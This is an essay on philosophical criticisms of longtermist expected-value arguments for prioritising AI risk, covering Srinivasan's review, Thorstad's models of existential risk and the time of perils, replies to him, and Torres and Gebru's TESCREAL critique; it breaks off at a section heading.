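# Critics of longtermism on the arithmetic of astronomical stakes for AI risk

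## The calculation and Srinivasan's objection to it

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Longtermists tend to worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. A well-known argument for putting these risks ahead of poverty and disease multiplies a reduction in the chance of extinction by the number of people who could live if humanity survives. According to the argument, even a tiny reduction gives a product larger than anything ordinary charity can offer.

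The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people, for example, has an expected value of 10 lives. In its usual form the argument also relies on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy people makes it better. On this view extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents every happy life that would have followed. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when possible people never come to exist can still think extinction terrible, but wouldn't count the astronomical number of future lives it prevents.

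### Bostrom's two sums

The standard source is Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which offers a cautious version of the sum and an extreme one. For the cautious version, suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. Multiplying gives

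10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8,

or a hundred million lives in expectation. Nobody has to leave the planet for this to work. (The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that even this figure is much too high, because lowering the risk once leaves the risks of all later centuries in place.)

The extreme version assumes that humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers. Bostrom puts the potential of such a civilisation at 10^52 lives. He then allows only a 1% chance that the estimate is right, which leaves 10^50, and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. So:

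10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

Bostrom's printed text, however, gives the value of the cut as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10^20 lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, a reader worked through the passage, got 10^30 and asked what had gone wrong. Another user checked the sum and agreed. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer still quoted the old wording without correction in *Dreaming in millennia* in June 2026.

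The mistake does not affect the argument, because 10^20 lives would outweigh any present-day cause just as 10^30 would. It is still a little disquieting that an ethical calculation can be off by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's priorities.

Critics attack different parts of the calculation. Expected lives saved are N × p × f, where N is the number of future lives, p is the chance of catastrophe, and f is the share of that chance that an action removes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand, and a research programme removes a thousandth of it, the cut in risk is one in a million. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, that cut is worth 10^10 lives, more than the whole present population of the world. Bostrom himself starts from the cut in risk, p × f, so his calculations don't specify how likely catastrophe is. The remaining part is the rule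 that one should choose the action with the highest product, which a critic could reject while accepting every figure above.

### A review of a book about charity

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published in the *London Review of Books* in September 2015. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. Most of the review is about charity and politics, including how MacAskill compares diseases, whether graduates should go into banking to give their salaries away, and why he writes so little about power in a book about global misery. Srinivasan does not object to all counting. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households and that MacAskill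 recommends for its proven results.

Srinivasan devotes two paragraphs to AI, using material from Bostrom and from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had attended an effective altruism conference on Google's campus in California that summer. Matthews described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming but was alarmed to hear several attendees call global poverty a "rounding error" beside the risk from AI. When he pressed people on how little anyone could do about that risk, they commonly answered that even a tiny chance of success was enough, given 10^52 future lives. Matthews replied with a story, which Ball reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). A wizard says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. You are almost certain that he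 is lying. By the attendees' reasoning you should pay anyway, because the small probability that he is telling the truth, multiplied by all those lives, still comes to an expected 10^32 lives saved. Bostrom calls this kind of case "Pascal's Mugging".

Srinivasan repeats Bostrom's figures of 10^52 and 1%, along with his mistaken figure of a hundred billion, and concludes that it is apparently better to work against a hypothetical risk than to help living people. She adds that the movement's logic leads to spending more money on computers, but this conflates building AI with studying how to keep it safe.

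Srinivasan's objections concern different things. Her complaint about uncertain figures concerns the arithmetic, particularly N, p and f. Her suspicion that the method gives its users the answers they want concerns their motives. She is also uncomfortable ranking hypothetical people above living ones, which is an objection to the answer and does not identify which part of the calculation produced it. Her claim that ethics begins from one's own point of view, if right, counts against the rule. She does not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe or propose another rule for choosing between bed nets and AI research. This limits what the review can establish about AI, though a review of a book on charity could hardly be expected to do either.

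### Uncertain figures

MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He took the historical odds of such a student becoming a member of Parliament, about one in thirty, estimated the resources that a member controls, and put the expected value of the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how the same method would work for a student who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since it would require putting a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world. She concludes more generally that "the more uncertain the figures, the less useful the calculation", and that past a certain point everyone falls back on common sense. She does not apply this to Bostrom's calculation, but she could have, because a galaxy full of minds running on computers is at least as unrecognisable as the world after the revolution.

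Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism*, quotes the passage about the revolutionary and uses it against the objection. A person who believes that revolution is worth attempting must already think, at least roughly, that its expected benefits exceed those of the alternatives. If she has no idea whether they do, it is hard to see why she should attempt it, especially when she could have saved a life instead. Rough estimates are therefore unavoidable, and the honest course is to make them and admit that they are contestable. This seems right as far as it goes, since a donor who buys bed nets because everything else is too speculative has also judged what everything else is worth.

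Multiplying the guesses does not necessarily improve them. Wenzlhuemer compares longtermist calculations to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors that are mostly unknown. The result looks like a finding, but its precision comes from the multiplication.

Still, a wildly uncertain calculation can be useful if no believable input would reverse the answer. Scott Alexander gives an example in his Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes*. By one estimate, a typical doctor adds 4 quality-adjusted life-years (each equal to a year of life in full health) per year by treating patients, and would add about 300 by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Even if the figure for treating patients were fifty times too low, donating would still add more.

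Alexander published this on 12 August 2015, a month before Srinivasan's review, in reply to Matthews. Their dispute is about a sharper form of the worry she raises. Matthews had pointed out that nobody knows how much $1,000 given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety organisation, changes the odds of doom. If it lowers them by 10^-17, and 10^52 lives are at stake, the donation saves 10^35 lives in expectation. If it lowers them by only 10^-66, it saves about 10^-14 of a life and is a waste of money. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell these cases apart.

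Alexander thinks we can, because no responsible person would ever use a number like 10^-66. To show how small it is, he imagines a researcher about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. In that second, a tornado sucks the researcher into the air (a chance of 10^-12), a meteorite hits him (10^-16) and terrorists blow him up (10^-15). Trump and Sanders have also faced each other in the presidential election (10^-4) and tied (10^-2), and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row (10^-16). Together, these events have a probability of 10^-65. Anyone who gives a donation a 10^-66 chance of averting disaster is therefore claiming that this scenario is ten times likelier than the donation's success.

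This succeeds as an answer to Matthews's number, since he meant "very unlikely" and wrote down something absurd. But the tornado example does not address the fact that the calculation needs an action's *net* effect on the risk. Research meant to make AI safe might also hasten dangerous AI or make it more respectable, so the relevant figure is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming. Each of those chances may be an ordinary probability while the difference between them is tiny or negative. We can learn little about that difference from intuitions about how likely a good project is to work.

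The comparison also depends on the assumed size of the future. MacAskill estimates, as Srinivasan reports, that $3,400 spent on bed nets saves a life, so $1,000 saves about 0.3 of one. On the extreme future of 10^52 lives, discounted to 10^50, a $1,000 donation to AI safety matches the nets if it cuts the risk by around 3 × 10^-51, and Alexander can surely say that a helpful donation does at least that much. On the cautious future of 10^16 lives, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^-17, and Matthews's more generous guess of 10^-17 would fall short. A supporter of AI safety will say that the real figure is far higher. If a billion dollars of research lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, each $1,000 would account for 10^-10 on average, which is a million lives even on the cautious future. That may be so, but the argument then depends entirely on an empirical guess about AI research,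 which careful arithmetic with large numbers cannot supply.

Alexander also replies to anyone who insists on 10^-66 for AI. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly well, it is vastly greater than 10^-66, and the same multiplication applies to it. This is a good defence of taking existential risk seriously in general, but it doesn't support the case about AI risk in particular, which is what bothered Matthews and Srinivasan.

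### What people want to hear

Srinivasan finds it more worrying that the model can "tell us exactly what we want to hear". She notes that Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who all made fortunes in technology, were funding research on existential risk, and suggests that anyone would like to believe their work has overwhelming humanitarian importance. Matthews had made the same point more bluntly when he said that the computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research.

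Taken alone, this is no evidence about the sum, since people can have flattering reasons for believing something true. It gains force because the inputs are uncertain, and wishful thinking can distort a guess about the year 3000 far more than a measured figure. But while guessed numbers may let technologists flatter themselves, they can also let a sceptic keep the priorities he started with. Alexander makes this complaint about Matthews, saying that he disliked the conclusion and added zeroes until it went away.

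In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to Matthews that the people focused on AI were a minority, and that several of the movement's main organisations still worked on global poverty. They also rejected the phrase "rounding error", arguing that the suffering of the poor matters now and that relieving it has good long-run effects. The sentiment is decent, but it does not engage with the calculation. Compared with 10^30 lives, any number of lives that aid can save *is* a rounding error. Anyone who denies this has to reject some part of the calculation, and Hutchinson and her colleague do not say which part.

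Matthews has since partly changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss AI. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would have been reacting to it, and he now thinks those institutions were poor forecasters. He also works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which he had profiled as a journalist, so readers who found the argument from motive persuasive in 2015 could apply it to him now. The retraction bears on whether AI would turn out to matter, and so indirectly on p. But Matthews says explicitly that his error was not a failure to adopt the AI worriers' exact assessment of the dangers, and he does not retract the wizard example.

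### Living people and the point of view of the universe

Srinivasan plainly regards the preference for future people over living ones as a sign that something has gone wrong, though it is less clear what. She might mean that possible people count for less than actual ones. If so, a modest discount would not help her, because Bostrom's extreme sum still yields 10^27 when each future person counts for a thousandth of a living one. She would have to say that the non-existence of future people is no loss at all, a serious position in population ethics that the review does not defend. She would also have to address the people alive today, whom an AI catastrophe of the kind in question would kill.

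Srinivasan's deeper argument is that ethics starts from one's own point of view, which she calls "unavoidably the scene of ethical action". MacAskill reasons differently. He visited a hospital in Ethiopia that treats women with fistula, a childbirth injury, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided against giving to the hospital's main charitable backer, because it was arbitrary that he had met these women and not others whom his money could help more. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this outlook "the point of view of the universe". For Srinivasan, you should sit with a bereaved friend because she is your friend, and it would miss the point to check first whether you had done enough good elsewhere. If Sidgwick's point of view cannot explain that, she suggests, it may be mistaken.

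In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that Srinivasan's appeal to one's own point of view repeats objections Bernard Williams made to utilitarianism in the 1970s, and that it proves too much. If being me, with my own life and projects, excuses me from saving a stranger, it should equally excuse me from the duty not to kill her, supposing that killing her mattered as much to my projects. Srinivasan could reply that duties not to kill are stricter than duties to save, as most people believe. But that reply relies on the distinction between killing and letting die, so the appeal to one's own point of view no longer explains by itself what morality may ask.

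McMahan is more critical of Srinivasan's charge that effective altruism is individualistic, in that it treats the world as fixed and asks only what one person should do at the margin. He accepts the description but denies that it is a fault, writing, "I am neither a community nor a state." He argues that a person has to decide what to do in light of what others will actually do, and that she may decide to spend her efforts on changing institutions.

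Chappell's reply matters more for the multiplication. He separates effective altruism from utilitarianism and asks only that promoting the general welfare be one central project in a life, alongside friendships and special obligations. On that view, Srinivasan can be entirely right about the bereaved friend without affecting the question of AI risk. Her argument may limit how much of a life or an income should be governed by the impersonal calculation, but it gives no guidance on how to divide whatever is left over for strangers. It is even less relevant to a government allocating a research budget, because a government has no friendships to weigh against the general welfare.

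## Thorstad's recalculation of the value of the future

David Thorstad accepts much more of the longtermist argument than Srinivasan does. He grants the total view and the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value, and disputes only the numbers, above all the number of future lives. He thinks longtermists have estimated how many people could live if all goes well, when they should have estimated the expected number.

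The gap between the two is large if catastrophe is likely, as many longtermists think. Toby Ord, a philosopher and leading longtermist, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad calls this kind of view existential risk pessimism and sets the risk at 20% in his examples. He argues that pessimism usually weakens the case for reducing the risk, though one would expect it to strengthen that case.

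### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He later published a revised version of the paper as *High risk, low reward*. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, which stays the same forever. Humanity gets through the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

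v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only 4v. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it secures the century itself, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. This value doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a less valuable future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century.

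Halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one, so it may seem fairer to compare reductions in percentage points. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case for reducing risk even further. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

If $1,000 of AI safety research lowers the risk by 10^-10, it saves a million expected lives under Bostrom's cautious estimate of the future population. In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk per century, the same research saves half an expected life if a billion people are alive at a time and five if ten billion are. Spending the $1,000 on bed nets would save about 0.3 of a life. AI safety research still saves more, but a modest error in the guess about its effectiveness could erase the difference.

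This is roughly the result Thorstad wants. He is arguing against the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. He allows that reducing the risk may still be "quite valuable", and that some efforts may be justified by their benefits to people alive today.

The obvious reply is that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, 60.5v. Growth adds far more value for an optimist who puts the risk at 0.2% per century. With squared growth, the same 10% cut is then worth 49,950v.

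If value grows exponentially, however, the sum becomes infinite when growth is fast enough to offset the risk. At 20% risk per century, growth of only 25% per century is enough. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

Assuming that one action lowers the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

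### If the danger is temporary

Most pessimists don't expect the risk to stay at 20% forever. They tend to believe the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, and he works out what would have to be true for it to succeed.

Let N now stand for the number of perilous centuries, and let V_SAFE be the value of the future once they are over. If the later risk is r_l per century, V_SAFE is v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

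fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE.

The first part is the gain during the perilous period, which is never worth more than one century. The second part is the gain from the safe future that follows, which can be enormous. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, but humanity reaches the safe future only if it also survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries.

With a risk of 20% during the perilous period and a 10% cut in this century's share of it, the values are as follows.

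| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

So the perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving, while the other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

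The formula also qualifies his claim that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk. The term r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting the risk by a given fraction becomes more valuable as the risk rises, up to 50%. Pessimism about later centuries does sharply reduce the value, but someone alarmed about AI in the 2030s need not share it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad argues that neither explains how these changes would end the danger so soon. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world under one government would multiply the number of people such a country's government cares about by at most twenty. That would be welcome, but the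 pessimist needs the risk to fall by a much larger factor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally should spend more and more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the danger, while pessimists blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries probably won't allocate resources optimally, because each would rather let the others pay.

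The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Sagan and others argue similarly that settling space would reduce the risk. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, so eliminating it would barely change his total estimate of one in six. Settlements on Mars would do little to reduce the remaining risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

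These objections show that nobody has made a convincing case for the time of perils hypothesis, but not that it is very unlikely. In 2022 Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false", while in the published paper he concludes more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. An unproven and probably false hypothesis can still have a one-in-ten chance of being true, and that chance matters a great deal.

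### Three mistakes in earlier estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, turns from the general model to longtermists' published estimates, starting with Bostrom's cautious one. Bostrom multiplies a risk reduction of 10^-8 by all the lives of the next billion years, so it has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that whole time. People today can influence the risk in a single century, which is a period risk. If period risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's 20%. A seemingly negligible reduction may therefore require making every century for a billion years almost perfectly safe.

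Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the existential risk from other sources that remains when one source is reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, and one of their models gave $18 to $50. Thorstad keeps their other assumptions, adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, and gets $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. The correction is large because biological risk is a tiny part of the total in that model. It would be similarly large for AI if AI were a minor risk among many, but someone who attributes most of the 20% to AI has much less background risk to account for.

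The remaining mistake is to assume that about as many people will live in a region as it could support, as longtermists often do. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. MacAskill's figure was 5 × 10^16 future people, which assumes that ten billion are alive at a time for another 500 million years.

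Thorstad's population correction is reasonable for estimates about human beings on Earth, but it doesn't affect the largest totals, such as Bostrom's 10^52, which depend on minds running on computers. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population section, partly because it is unclear whether they are possible or valuable and partly because their numbers might follow quite different rules. He later notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. If so, accounting for how populations change makes digital minds more important to the total, and falling human birth rates barely affect it.

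### AI as a way out of danger

Thorstad's list of arguments for the time of perils leaves out the one that matters most for AI, which is that AI might itself end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions this argument in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but sets it aside because it raises questions too difficult to settle in a paper. That is a fair reason, but it means that his case against the hypothesis doesn't address what many people worried about AI expect. They think the arrival of very advanced AI will either be a catastrophe or provide the means to prevent later ones.

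*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) comes closest to an answer. The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, a system takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent. After 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and by month 18 the curve has no upper limit. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

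Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling steadily only because companies put more money and labour into the research. Chips also run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be made arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot be sped up, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Ability also grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

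Thorstad also finds the arguments for sustained gains from self-improvement weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally better machines, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence that such gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

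These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes eighteen months, but the time of perils hypothesis doesn't depend on one. In Thorstad's own table, a perilous period of two centuries still gives 160v. Several decades of ordinary progress could make AI capable of ending the danger, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Even his bottleneck example allows research to go ten times faster, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. He would do better to question whether any AI, however capable, would make the world safe for millions of years.

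The same point applies to the dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarised the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The scenario came with separate numerical forecasts. The forecasters did not expect every detail to come true. One of them, Eli Lifland, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he had given the AI's particular goal in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

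Thorstad discusses the forecast in a blog series arguing that people have exaggerated existential risks. A post from early January 2026 covers the part that estimates when AI will master certain benchmarks and then adds time for the gap between benchmarks and real work. The forecasters have since moved their dates closer. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

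By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. The first step of the singularity hypothesis, in which AI helps to build better AI, has therefore been observed. This is still short of a thousandfold increase in intelligence, and it doesn't refute Thorstad's argument about how long rapid growth can last. Whether the automated coder arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2050 affects how urgently anyone should act, but it makes almost no difference to the value of the future, since all three dates fall within the first perilous century.

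### A small chance of lasting safety

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the most damaging reply to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025). He accepts Thorstad's formulas but accounts for our uncertainty about which numbers to put in them. He argues that even if Thorstad's corrections make reducing extinction risk a hundred times less valuable, it still easily beats any short-term cause. To cancel the huge numbers, one would have to think there is almost no chance of ever reducing the risk to nearly zero, and he sees no good reason to think so.

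A calculation shows how strong this is. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but give a 1% chance to its falling after two centuries to 10^-8 per century. Your average estimate of the later risk is then about 19.8%, and putting that average into the simple model makes the future worth about 4v. But this is the wrong way to average. Expected value requires working out what the future is worth in each case and weighting the results. If the risk does fall to 10^-8, V_SAFE is about 10^8 v. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth

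0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10^8 v = 1,600,000v,

and a 1% chance of that adds 16,000v. The other 99% of your credence adds about a tenth of a century.

A risk of 10^-8 per century means humanity lasts ten billion years on average, which is longer than the Earth will stay habitable. If humanity never leaves Earth and has only a billion years, the 1% chance adds about 1,500v instead, which is still nearly a hundred times the 16v that Thorstad's table gives for a later risk of 0.1%. The ten-billion-year case would add less than 0.1v, the value in the simple model, only if its probability were below one in 16 million.

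Uncertainty also weakens the criticism of Bostrom's cautious calculation. Thorstad's figure of two in a million assumes the risk is the same in every century. If there is a 1% chance of lasting safety after two centuries, humanity already has a better than one-in-two-hundred chance of surviving for a billion years. Lowering the cumulative risk by 10^-8 then requires lowering this century's risk by only about 1.4 in a million, without making later centuries any safer.

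Thorstad can reply that a 1% credence is too high. A later risk of 10^-8 would have to include every source of danger, even technologies nobody has imagined, and it would have to last. He points out that keeping the average risk at one in a million is already hard, because a single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds as much as a hundred thousand generations at that average. Each generation would also have to make sacrifices mainly for people it will never meet, with no way to punish successors who refuse to do the same. These reasons support a low credence, but they don't seem to justify one as low as one in 16 million, particularly if a stable system of AI enforcement might solve the problem of careless successors.

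Thorstad also warns against judging each correction alone. Background risk, population and ethical considerations could each lower the value of reducing risk by a few orders of magnitude, and together they could make it comparable to the value of ordinary causes. This argument works only if the corrections hold in the cases that contribute most to the sum. Background risk doesn't reduce the value of a future in which that risk has gone, and falling human birth rates do little to reduce the value of a future full of digital minds. Thorstad's remaining objection is to giving such futures a "nontrivial probability", which he calls a gambit.

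## Torres and Gebru on the ideology behind the numbers

Thorstad doubts that futures full of digital minds are likely, but he grants for argument's sake that they would be enormously valuable. Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru object to the desire for such futures. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist, and Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. They trace this desire to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. They think these ideologies also drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across as wide a range of tasks as a person does.

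### Seven names

Torres explained the acronym in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The paper with Gebru, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to turn themselves into something "posthuman", with much longer lives and greater abilities.
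- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s that hopes for limitless growth in intelligence and order.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon make change too fast to comprehend.
- Cosmism, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, here meaning the community around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009 to improve people's reasoning.
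- Effective Altruism and longtermism.

Torres compares the seven ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into one another. Each grew out of earlier ones, often through the same people. Bostrom, for example, was an active Extropian in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he became a leading longtermist. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList", a loose test that would include someone who gives to malaria charities and belongs to LessWrong.

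In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan argues that the TESCREAL label groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, expects AGI to kill everyone and wants research stopped indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On whether to build AGI, then, Yudkowsky is much closer to Torres than to Andreessen. The label is much more useful for tracing where ideas came from than for predicting what someone thinks should be done.

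### From eugenics to AI products

The paper's argument starts with Francis Galton and the eugenics movement that followed him. Gebru and Torres divide that history into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in a guide to the paper.

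Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survived. Their evidence includes racist messages on the Extropians' mailing list and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom lists as an existential risk "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones. They also cite a former effective altruist's account of a system the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people, which deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low value to work on poverty or climate.

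Many of the people who promise that AGI will bring a utopia of abundance, immortality and space settlement also warn that it could destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres call these hopes and fears two sides of the same coin, since both make AGI the most important thing in the world.

Gebru and Torres argue that the race towards AGI harms people now. Developers build systems for no particular purpose, so nobody can design proper tests of what those systems should and should not do. The training data are too large to document. The environmental costs and unsafe outputs fall mostly on marginalised groups. Companies then avoid accountability by describing their products as if they were people, or by presenting themselves as "AI safety" organisations that protect humanity's future. Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

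Torres and Gebru's strongest argument is about testing, and it doesn't depend on the link to eugenics. An engineer can check a translation program against translations, but no list of tests covers every use of a system meant for everything. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes making AGI the field's goal, partly because researchers cannot agree on what it is. A system with a clear task can still do harm, as a biased program for screening job applicants does, but an auditor knows what to test it for.

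The claim that these ideologies *drive* the race is harder to establish. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits and says ideology is the other part of the explanation. But a company could expect to make money from a general-purpose system even if nobody there had heard of cosmism, and Brennan points out that many people working on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

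The critique of the longtermist calculation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the idea's origins discredit it, that the total view is false, and that people use the calculation to excuse harm.

### What the ancestry shows

An idea with disreputable origins can still be true, and in this case those origins account for only part of the calculation. Expected value comes from the mathematics of gambling, and utilitarians such as Sidgwick held the total view independently of transhumanism. Transhumanism contributes the assumption that minds can run on computers, which Bostrom uses to reach his figure of 10^52 lives. His cautious figure of 10^16 assumes only ordinary people living on Earth, so it would still hold if every transhumanist assumption were rejected.

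For the origins to count against the numbers, Gebru and Torres would have to find an estimate that rests on a prejudice and changes when the prejudice is removed. "Dysgenic pressures" is a real example, an item on Bostrom's list of risks that comes from an old eugenic fear. Removing it, however, doesn't change the entry for AI. A shared background could also bias guesses about how dangerous AI is, which is close to Srinivasan's worry about whom the calculation flatters. That is a reason to get estimates from people with other backgrounds, though their estimates might be similar.

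The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker challenges the numbers more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that space empires and uploaded minds are scientifically implausible. If he is right, the largest estimates of future lives lose their basis, regardless of who first imagined those futures, but the estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth would remain.

### Counting people who may never exist

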